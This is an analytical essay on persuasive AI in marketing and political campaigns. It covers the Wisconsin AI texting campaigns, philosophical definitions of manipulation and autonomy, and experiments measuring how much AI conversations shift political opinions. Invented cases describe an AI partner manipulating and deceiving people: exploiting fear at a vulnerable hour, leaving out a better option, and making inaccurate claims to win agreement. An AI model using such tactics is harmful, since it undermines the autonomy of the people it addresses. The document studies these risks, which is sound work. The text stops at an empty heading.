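# Persuasive AI in Marketing and Political Campaigns: Risks to the Autonomy of the People It Addresses

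## How an AI is set to persuade, and the terms needed to judge it

Persuasive AI is software that companies, campaigns and other organisations use to try to change what people believe, buy or vote for. Older versions choose which advert or video to show someone. Newer versions, such as a shopping assistant on a retailer's site or a chatbot that texts on behalf of a candidate, can hold a long conversation with one person and answer objections as they arise. Someone outside the conversation sets its goal. These newer systems run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. The industries that might use them are large. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI-driven persuasion, put world advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, and spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election at more than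 $14 billion.

### One campaign, from the first text to the voter file

Wisconsin voters elected a new state Supreme Court justice in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections), supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and hired Convos, a startup that runs AI text conversations for campaigns. A spokesperson for Taylor's campaign said it could not control outside groups, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

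Campaigns set up a texting agent by giving it documents and instructions. New clients of Convos feed candidate biographies, policies and event details into its system, co-founder Andrew Missey explained in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. In Wisconsin, the material included Taylor's voting history and policy positions, Deseret News (2026) reported. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes texting agents in general as having both campaign-approved material and directions on how to engage voters.

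Such directions usually go in the system prompt, a text that the operator puts before every conversation and that the model takes into account in each reply. It can set a name, a tone, forbidden topics and a goal. The person talking to the model normally never sees it. For the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one system prompt that gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another gave it the covert goal without specifying techniques, along with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A client can therefore dictate the method, or set only the goal and leave the method to the model.

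The next step is the opening text. Defend Our Courts sent messages to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. One message asked whether the recipient had questions about Taylor's record and added, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told National Public Radio that in almost all campaigns a human writes and sends this first message, and the AI takes over once someone replies (Javaid, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). In the Campaigns & Elections account, however, the agent itself sends the "starter texts". Convos advises clients to keep the opener to a sentence, an introduction and a question, because the aim is to get a reply.

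More than 10,000 Wisconsinites replied in under three weeks, roughly one in a hundred of those who got a text. The software then carried on the conversations. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, says it responds within 30 seconds and in any language. It can wait to ask for a vote, a donation or an hour of volunteering. Missey (2026), in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, advises campaigns that a request is far more likely to succeed after a few exchanges have built some rapport, when it feels like "a natural next step instead of a cold ask". The friendly question-and-answer stage therefore helps to persuade people, even if it also informs them.

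Campaigns can learn from voters' conversations with AI agents. Convos gives its clients detailed information on the questions, concerns and frustrations that come up most often, Carroll told Deseret News. A competing product, IONCandidate, which the AI firm aKillion sells with the texting company Subtext, adds every exchange to the individual voter's file. It then groups voters by what they have said, whereas older methods relied on age or postcode. What a voter tells the agent can therefore determine which messages they receive months later.

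Taylor won by such a wide margin that the result cannot show whether the conversations persuaded anyone. Controlled experiments provide better evidence, and several have found that talking with an AI can shift political opinions.

### The sellers' figures

Nobody outside the industry has counted how many campaigns used such agents in the 2026 midterm elections, and the available numbers come from companies that sell them. Carroll told Javaid that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that target by July. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the rival firm Vector Political, reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in the first half of the year. Santalucia also said that 5 to 10% of people respond, that 10 to 20% of those continue for ten texts or more, and that some talk to the agent "for hours".

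If each of Vector's texts had gone to a different person, a response rate of 5 to 10% would mean at least 125,000 people replying, several times the number of conversations. Either the firm texted many people more than once, or it counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. A reply is also a weak sign of interest, since many replies are simply requests to stop, as Carroll (2026) concedes in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*. Subtext advertises a "peak" response rate of 4.77% for IONCandidate, but in the one campaign for which it gives totals, nearly 71,000 texts drew replies from 2% of recipients and brought in 115 donations, about one for every 600 texts.

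Clients rarely discuss their use of the tool. Santalucia said that some regard it as a trade secret, and that it is "very muddy" how the public will react. Republicans have moved faster than Democrats, and *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, from the news site Axios, reports that one Republican operative described plans for AI agents that would phone voters. But some Democrats use AI too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used a texting agent even though he described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI". He said it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

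Some people in the industry also have doubts. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". Josh Justice told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, though a disclaimer would make it much better. His company sells older kinds of campaign texting, so it has a stake in the matter.

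### Client, AI partner and addressee

The Wisconsin texts involved three parties, and the same three appear in commerce. The client is the organisation that wants to change someone's mind, such as a political committee, retailer or brand. The addressee is the person whose mind the client wants to change. The AI partner is the conversational system that talks to the addressee. The vendor and the developer of the underlying model can each restrict what the AI partner will do.

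"Partner" here means only a conversation partner, something whose replies depend on what the other side has just written. It does not imply consciousness, friendship or a common purpose. The word can still suggest a common purpose where none exists, because people who call each other partners usually share one.

For much of a conversation, the client and the addressee want the same thing. A voter who asks where to vote gets a correct answer, which the client is glad to supply. Carroll has this in mind when he calls Convos "just as much a tool for the voter", since anyone who has received a text can write back at any point in the campaign and get an immediate answer. The client's and voter's interests diverge when an undecided voter asks which candidate suits them better, because the honest answer may be the opponent, and the client has not paid for that answer. Carroll told Wisconsin Public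 Radio that, unlike ChatGPT or Gemini, the assistant relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts. This should make it less likely to invent a policy, but it also means that one side of the contest chose every fact the assistant could offer.

Information raises a similar conflict. A voter may mention a sick parent or a lost job to get a useful answer, while the client gains a lasting record of what worries that voter. Their interests can also conflict over attention, since the voter may want only a quick reply, and Missey urges campaigns to judge their outreach by engagement and relationship-building. The AI partner has no stake in any of this. Its conduct depends on its instructions and on how the developer trained the model, and the addressee can inspect neither. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, described this problem to Javaid. Even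 with an AI that claimed to give good information, she said, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

In Wisconsin, the client opened the conversation, and its first message named the candidate. The client can be much harder to spot when the addressee has come to the AI partner for another reason. *Artificial Influence* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and is told the name of a restaurant that paid for the mention. The same companion could ask what the user thought of last night's debate and steer the conversation towards doubts about one candidate.

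### What an advert or a canvasser cannot do

A good canvasser on a doorstep listens, adapts and answers back, while an advert reaches millions of people but can't respond to them. An AI partner combines the advert's reach with the canvasser's responsiveness. According to Missey, answering 20,000 replies used to be hard, even though sending 100,000 messages never was.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for treating persuasive generative AI as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach in real time to what the person has just said. Long interactions allow persuasion in steps so small that the person may not notice them. No human reviews most of the exchanges. Human involvement matters because a volunteer who receives an ugly script can refuse to read it out or can tell a journalist.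 Subtext markets IONCandidate as needing no "manual oversight", although the product passes sensitive or complex conversations to staff.

Replacing people with software also lowers costs. Once a campaign has set up the agent, further conversations take no volunteer time, and Subtext tells political committees that they can spend the money saved on advertising. The software can also keep every word of a conversation and use it again, whereas canvassers' notes are short and the next caller may not read them.

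The AI partner can also look impartial, which a television spot rarely does. Defend Our Courts and Convos presented theirs as a way to help voters "make an informed decision", and it introduced itself as a virtual assistant, a phrase people know from products that work for the user. An alert reader would still see a sign of sponsorship in the Wisconsin text, which mentioned Taylor's record "and why it matters". IONCandidate drops any appearance of neutrality by writing in the candidate's own voice, which can make people wrongly feel that they have the candidate's personal attention.

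### Six words for influence

Writers on influence use the same terms but do not always define them the same way. An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A candidate for mayor promises to extend a bus line, and her campaign's AI is texting an undecided voter whose elderly mother depends on the bus.

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. This covers nearly everything the AI partner might do to win this voter. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the person must be able to resist, at least in theory, which excludes coercion. Some philosophers use the word only for appeals to reason. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, adopts the broad sense because a system told to change someone's opinion will probably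 mix rational and manipulative methods, and researchers need a word for the mixture.

In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. For example, the AI partner tells the voter whom it speaks for, describes the new route and its cost, and tells her where to find the city budget. She can check all of this and still vote for someone else.

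Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, though theories differ on where it begins. Suppose the voter mentioned two weeks ago that her mother had slipped on the ice. The AI partner waits until late evening, describes an old woman alone at a dark bus stop and asks whether the voter could forgive herself. Even if every sentence is true, the message works through dread, and she learns nothing about the bus line.

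Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs. For example, the AI partner tells the voter that the rival candidate will scrap the existing route, when the rival has no such plan. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that some philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which defines these terms for AI agents that influence one another, lists two skills that deception requires: working out what the target cannot verify and keeping a false story consistent.

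Coercion, as the same paper defines it, involves making threats and attaching penalties to a choice, so the target's beliefs about the bus line need not change. In this example, the AI partner would warn the voter that her private messages about her mother will go to her employer unless she supports the candidate.

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or changing the incentives much. For example, when the voter asks who is running for mayor, the AI partner names all four candidates and describes each accurately, but puts its own candidate at the top of the list.

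Real exchanges seldom fit just one of these definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A texting agent could just as easily send the route map first and the message about the dark bus stop an hour later. Many of the definitions also depend on belief or intent, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* notes are hard to apply to software. This is partly easier when the software works for a campaign, because the campaign plainly intends to win the vote. But the campaign may never have asked for the message about the dark bus stop, which a model given only that goal could have come up with by itself.

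## When influence takes away a person's freedom to decide

Every sentence in the message about the dark bus stop could be true, and the message could still seem an unfair way to win a vote. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about what makes such influence unfair. Many of their answers appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices for reasons that are their own. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) follows a common practice and divides autonomy into two conditions. Competency means being able to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means that the person would, on reflection, accept the values and desires behind the choice as their own. Someone can buy a sandwich autonomously without reflecting in this way, as long as they could do so and would still accept their reasons if they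 did.

Manipulation is supposed to damage one or both. It is hard to say which influences do so, because friends, advertisers and candidates all play on feelings, and few people would call a cheerful tone an attack on their freedom.

### Four definitions of manipulation

Susser and colleagues argue that "manipulation is hidden influence". On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried to work out what was affecting them. Hiding the influence matters because people can take into account an influence they know about. In their clearest example, a psychiatrist manipulates people by showing an advert only to those who seem depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst, whereas a doctor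 who puts contact details on a health website informs people already looking for one.

Some manipulation is done openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn 30. She knows exactly why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

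Klenk's second objection does not depend on such examples. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator once the buyer sees what he is doing, even though the salesman has changed nothing. Governments might then conclude that they should educate buyers and leave sellers alone. Susser and colleagues suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts at the covert kind. That may be true of the salesman, but Janice's father hides nothing and still gets his way.

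The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he wrote that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Noggle's 2018 survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, illustrates this family of views with Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and makes him suspicious and jealous without good reason.

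Nagging is harder to explain with this definition. A teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone may wear the parent down without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his theory to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. But a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet house may have made a sensible decision rather than a mistake.

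In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) writes as a lawyer seeking a definition that regulators could use. He considers influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's "capacity for reflection and deliberation." The word "sufficiently" excludes cases such as a friend describing an option warmly, and "to the extent" makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is an extreme case. A milder example is a public warning that neglecting some precaution will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from one in 100,000 to three. The warning is accurate, but it relies on alarm that the actual numbers would not cause.

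Sunstein raises a problem for his own definition of manipulation in a footnote. People rightly make some judgements without deliberating, such as whether they like a food or find someone attractive. Someone who uses vivid pictures to change such a judgement may be manipulating them, even though the judgement did not require deliberation. Sunstein grants that his definition may not cover all manipulation.

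In Klenk's own definition, a manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method shows the person any reasons they have for doing it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because skilled manipulators take great care over technique. His model case is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos that keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch them. The feature fits the definition even if no engineer intended any particular recommendation, because Klenk looks at what the system is for.

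This definition is broad. Parents who coax a small child without explaining anything count as manipulators, and Klenk accepts this result, adding that manipulation is often permissible. Dressing up for a job interview would probably count too. An AI partner can therefore be manipulative in Klenk's sense without having done anything wrong. Klenk's list of unsolved problems includes the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

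### A savings bond at twenty to midnight

An invented case shows the differences. A bank gives the AI partner in its app the goal of selling a five-year savings bond. Mara, who is 56, once told the app that she dreads running out of money in old age. At 11.40 one night, just after she has looked at her pension forecast, the AI partner sends her a message saying that inflation is reducing the value of her savings, her current account pays no interest, and the bond pays 4% a year if she leaves the money alone for five years. All of this is true, but the message leaves out another account at the same bank, which pays 3.8% and allows withdrawals at any time. Mara asks two questions, gets accurate answers and puts £30,000 into the bond, giving up access to her money for £60 a year more than the other account would pay.

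If Mara's finances are sound and her dread is exaggerated, the sale counts as manipulation under all four definitions, though for different reasons. The definitions give different results when the details change.

| Version of the case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty state of mind (Noggle, 1996) | Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
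| As told above | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a degree | Yes |
| The message explains its timing and mentions the other account | No | Only if it still tries to alarm her more than her finances justify | Less, perhaps not at all | Yes, if the bank chose the wording only because it sells |
| The timing stays hidden, but her fear is justified and the bond suits her best | Yes | No | Yes, to a degree | Yes |
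| A full, balanced comparison arrives in the morning, because tests show that balance sells best | No | No | No | Yes |

The second version suggests that disclosure may not solve the problem, because an explanation removes the secrecy but may not calm a frightened person at twenty to midnight. In the third version, Noggle's is the only definition under which the bank does not manipulate Mara, because she ends up worried about something worth worrying about and attends to the right facts. In the fourth, Klenk's definition gives a different result from all the others. To apply it, an investigator would need to know how the bank chose its messages, which a transcript of the conversation would not show. To apply the other definitions, the investigator would have to find out what Mara knew about the timing, whether her fears matched her finances, or how much thought she was able to give the decision.

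Perhaps nobody at the bank chose 11.40. Software that tries different times of day and keeps the ones that produce sales could arrive at Mara's worst moment without anyone having thought of it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, as does Sunstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to deal with this: dropping the requirement of intention, calling the result merely "manipulation-like", or blaming designers who took too little care to prevent it. The philosopher Marcia Baron had already argued, about human beings, that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough. Her test fits the bank well, because the bank wanted the sale and set no limits on how the software might get it.

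### When a bad process ends well

Suppose interest rates fall soon afterwards and Mara profits from the bond. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the way someone influences a person, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or a choice and the change is bad for the person. Mara has therefore suffered process harm but no outcome harm. A neighbour who bought the same bond after receiving complete and balanced advice, and then urgently needed the money, would have suffered a loss but no process harm. The distinction matters in practice because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, prohibit manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

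Susser and colleagues argue that the fundamental harm of manipulation lies in the process of influence. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and wakes one day to find it gone. He would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious about what had changed him. A benevolent manipulator leaves people in a similar position, better off but unable to explain their own conduct. Sunstein adds an argument based on welfare. People usually know their own circumstances better than anyone trying to steer them, and a persuader who had their interests at heart could normally just explain, so the choice to manipulate is itself a reason for suspicion.

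Not everyone agrees that any of this amounts to a loss of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually do not take choice away, because they rely on their victims to make a choice. She also thinks an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship would be dull without it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues against Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that a technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence.

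Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "autonomy." Mara still has autonomy as a general capacity, and the next morning she can reason as well as ever, but this particular decision was less autonomous because the bank arranged which reasons she had in view and how she felt about them. Massimo Renzo's account, also in the encyclopedia, explains how the bank can wrong Mara even though her capacity survives. A manipulator uses a person's reasoning for someone else's ends, as the bank used Mara's prudence to sell the bond. The larger claim, that living with persuasive AI wears down the capacity itself, would need evidence gathered over years.

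### Nudges that learn from refusal

The best-known defence of steering people without arguing with them starts from the fact that every seller has to present products in some order and at some time of day. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the case in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A cafeteria manager must put something at the front of the counter. If any arrangement will affect what people eat, the manager may as well put the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Customers who want the cake can still take it.

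The first half of this defence is weaker than it looks. Any layout influences people, but that does not justify choosing one that exploits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

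A defender of nudges must therefore rely on other conditions, mainly easy exit and openness. The usual test is defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. A discussion of Sunstein's work in The New Republic observed that defaults leave the alternatives available, so nobody can complain that they had no chance to act otherwise. For weighty matters such as organ donation, where it would be wrong to take advantage of inertia, the institution can require people to choose. Sunstein points to evidence that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy, and he does not consider a default manipulative if the official hides nothing.

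Openness can make a nudge less effective, however. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, imagines a sign at the cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier dishes are more prominent because this makes customers more likely to choose them. The sign might make the arrangement fair but less effective. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Sunstein holds that a person's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency alone cannot.

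Yeung's main argument is that this defence no longer covers what software can do. She contrasts a speed hump, which is fixed and the same for every driver, with Google Maps, which follows the car, takes in live traffic data and gives new directions when the driver ignores the old ones. She calls this second kind of influence a "hypernudge". It adjusts each person's options in response to what that person has just done, sends the data back to the company for other uses, and refines the whole system by comparing that person with the rest of the population. She wrote before today's chatbots existed, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations fits her description closely.

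Both conditions are harder to meet here. Mara can easily turn down the bond on Monday, but the software can then use her refusal to choose a different argument on Thursday. Even if she rejects every offer, she can escape the influence only if she stops using the app. Openness is difficult because a short notice can't describe messages that vary with each customer's mood the way a sign can describe a fruit counter. Yeung argues that a full notice would overwhelm the reader and a simple one would leave out what matters. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. Companies also collect data for purposes they have not yet thought of and so cannot describe. Even someone who has knowingly agreed to share personal data has not agreed to be deceived with it.

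Her comparison also shows a limit of the argument. Drivers choose their own destination, and most are glad when the software finds another way there. Constant adjustment is troubling mainly when someone else has chosen the goal, as the bank did. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she relies more on reasoning than on measurement, and Akbulut and colleagues report that later experiments on personalised AI messages gave conflicting results. If tailoring turns out to have a small effect, exit and openness would still be problems in principle, but less urgent ones.

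### When the AI has the better argument

The concerns so far have been about timing, emotion and omission. An AI could avoid all three and simply argue well, as the texting agent in the mayoral race did when it referred the voter to the city budget. Large experiments reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues found that AI persuasion depended mainly on how much factual content the replies contained. One objection is that if AI changes people's minds this way, it treats them as able to weigh reasons, and anyone who respects autonomy should welcome it. Susser and colleagues themselves regard persuasion by reasons as almost always acceptable.

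The objection is stronger because the opposing view is condescending. Protecting adults from a good argument because it might convince them hardly respects their judgement. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe many sales practices as manipulative. She suspects that they use the label because customers make choices the two economists consider irrational. Someone who dislikes a voter's choice could make the same mistake by calling the AI that influenced it manipulative.

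Klenk's answer is not decisive. He considers a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she has calculated that these will win the election. On his definition she is still a manipulator, since she would drop the arguments if something else worked better. But the voters have heard good reasons and can test them, whatever her motives. Her indifference to the method does help predict later behaviour. A client that uses facts because they sell has no reason to keep using them once its tests show that fear works better, and nobody outside would see the change of policy.

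The inequality between an AI persuader and the person it addresses becomes serious when the AI argues for only one side. The AI can answer any point within seconds and never tires, whereas the person is tired, busy and new to the subject. This inequality alone does not take away the person's freedom to decide, just as a patient who follows a doctor's well-explained advice has not lost any freedom because the doctor knows more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that even someone who keeps pressing rational arguments on a person who has asked them to stop seems overbearing rather than manipulative. In a courtroom, one brilliant advocate is tolerable because the other side has an advocate too. A voter on her phone has no advocate of her own, and she may fail to think of the objection that an informed opponent would raise at once.

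The number of claims is a bigger problem for the objection, because it casts doubt on whether the persuasion is rational at all. Persuasion is rational only if the person can test the evidence. Suppose an AI partner makes 25 factual claims in a ten-minute conversation, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take the addressee an hour and a quarter, and almost nobody will do that. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 are right is only about 28%. An addressee who doesn't check is relying on trust, as people do with a doctor, but the AI partner lacks the professional duties that give people reason to trust a doctor. Checking would not reveal omissions either. Mara could have verified every sentence about the bond and still not have learned of the other account. A client could largely address these problems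 by having its AI partner make fewer claims, give sources and volunteer the best point on the other side.

One client can also hold the same kind of conversation with a million people at once. Yeung treats this scale as a central difference between a speed hump, which affects a car or two at a time, and a Facebook algorithm, which can affect millions. Adverts also reach millions, but rivals and journalists can see and answer them. They can do little to answer private conversations that each differ slightly. This is mostly a worry about elections and markets as a whole, since the millionth voter to hear a sound argument is no less free than the first. When a great many people receive the same selection of facts from one source, the errors in it no longer cancel out, and public debate has less chance to correct them. There is less to worry about if rival campaigns have equally good systems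 and voters hear from both.

The last reply concerns who holds power, not the quality of the argument. Political philosophers in the republican tradition understand freedom as the absence of domination, meaning power over someone that they cannot contest. Domination can exist without interference, as in their stock example of a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave remains unfree because everything depends on the master's goodwill. An AI partner's honesty can depend on a company's goodwill in much the same way. The bank may instruct it to compare products fairly and then rewrite the system prompt overnight, and Mara would have no way of knowing and nobody to appeal to. Yeung describes conditions in which such power can grow: a vast imbalance between companies like Google and any single user, algorithms protected by trade secrecy, and services that people find hard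 to live without.

Domination is the only one of these replies that would still apply if the AI partner argued perfectly, but it does not apply everywhere. A voter who can reply "stop" and read about the candidates elsewhere is hardly under the power of the committee that texted her. Someone who relies on a single assistant for news, shopping and advice about money is much closer to being dominated. She would need a way to contest that power, such as a right to see the assistant's instructions, an independent body to complain to, or an easy way to move to a rival service. Better arguments would not help her. Critics can fairly answer that newspaper owners and supermarkets have long held similar power, so supporters of the argument may be condemning more than they intend.

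### Asking people once they know

These disputes suggest a practical test, which is to tell people how the influence worked and ask whether they accept having reached their decision that way. The test follows from the authenticity condition, under which a choice is a person's own if they would stand by the reasons for it. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Sunstein writes that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards, when people ask why nobody let them decide for themselves.

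If Mara read in the bank's records that the software picked 11.40 because she was anxious and left out the account paying 3.8%, she would probably feel used. The voter would probably not mind learning that a texting agent described the bus route because she had asked about buses. The test separates these cases without requiring agreement on which definition of manipulation is correct.

The test can mislead, though. People tend to forgive how they reached a decision if it turned out well for them, so the question should be about the method and, if possible, be asked before anyone knows the outcome. A shopper who has met countdown clocks on every website may also stop objecting to them, but this could reflect resignation rather than approval. Sunstein insists that the standard is objective and depends on whether the persuader sufficiently engaged people's judgement, whatever they believe about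 it. His word "justified" matters for the same reason, because some people feel betrayed by a fair argument that they regret losing. People's answers to the test are therefore evidence about whether manipulation occurred, but they can't settle it.

Influence over a long period is the hardest case. If an AI companion has spent a year building up someone's trust in one political party, she will judge that influence using opinions it helped to form. Her approval of it is therefore worth much less than Mara's would be the morning after a single message.

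A person who asks beforehand to be influenced avoids some of these problems. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use whatever techniques she can, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Her methods might look bad to an outsider, but he chose both the goal and the help. Mara could likewise ask her bank's app to send her alarming messages whenever she is about to overspend, even at twenty to midnight.

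## Changing political opinions through argument and information

The invented cases of Mara and the mayoral voter can show what might be wrong with an influence, but measuring its strength requires experiments. The largest experiments so far concern politics. The researchers take the client's place by choosing a position and writing the system prompt. They then compare people's opinions after a conversation with the AI partner to their earlier opinions or to those of a control group. In these studies, the AI partners mostly argue at length, making many factual claims.

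### One conversation, step by step

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reproduce an exchange about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that American state colleges charge state residents. The AI introduced itself as an AI designed to discuss and persuade, named the topic and asked for the participant's first thoughts. The participant opposed the idea. The AI called this a common concern and asked why, suggesting the cost to taxpayers as a possible reason. The participant agreed that cost was a worry and added that colleges have limited places.

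The AI partner only then argued its case. It answered the worry about cost by saying that these students go on to better-paid jobs and pay more tax, and that California and Texas had gained from similar policies. It answered the worry about room by saying that many state colleges have unfilled places, and that students often have to live in the state for a long time and finish high school there to qualify. The participant accepted the long-term benefits but objected that the immediate problems remained. The AI partner answered this narrower objection in the same way and asked whether the participant was satisfied.

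The opening questions are polite, but the answers also help the model choose among its many possible arguments and skip objections this person does not have. Calling the worry reasonable makes a quarrel less likely. The specific claims then give the person something new to think about, and any point they concede narrows the disagreement. The reply about cost and room contained about half a dozen factual claims but named no study that the participant could have looked up.

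The AI writes nearly all the words in such a conversation. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the median participant wrote 68 words and the median AI partner 614. In the second, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words and participants a median of 50.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Argyle and co-authors (2025) found little evidence that interaction or tailoring persuaded people much better than a single generic message. Length may explain part of the gap that Hackenburg's team measured. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for the AI to make more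 points than fit into 200 words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of answering someone from the effect of saying more.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg's team ran three studies with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the results in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The studies covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for a fixed position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The team's preprint gives a total of 76,977 participants, while a separate summary of the paper gives 42,357. Some people may have taken part more than once.

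Effects are measured in points on the 100-point scale. An effect of ten points means that the average answer moved from, say, 40 to 50, not that ten people in every hundred changed sides. When the system prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved the average by 8.3 points. The researchers then tested which changes increased this figure and whether those changes also affected the accuracy of the models' claims.

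| Change | Added effect on opinion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave all of them the same further training |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 13 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | 2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
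| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear effect | 5 percentage points more accurate claims |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | Fewer accurate claims, by 10 to 16 percentage points in the most persuasive models |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.4 points | Not part of this comparison |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size but differ in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the team predicted from a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest model then available.

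Post-training for persuasion also increased the effect, mainly in open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the AI partner drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same, and no large developer could stop it. The method added much less to the commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

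The most effective of the eight strategies was simply telling the model to supply facts and evidence. This worked better than storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's personal experiences). Psychologists and campaigners had high hopes for the last two, but both did worse than the bare instruction to persuade. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by commercial developers.

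### More claims, and more false ones

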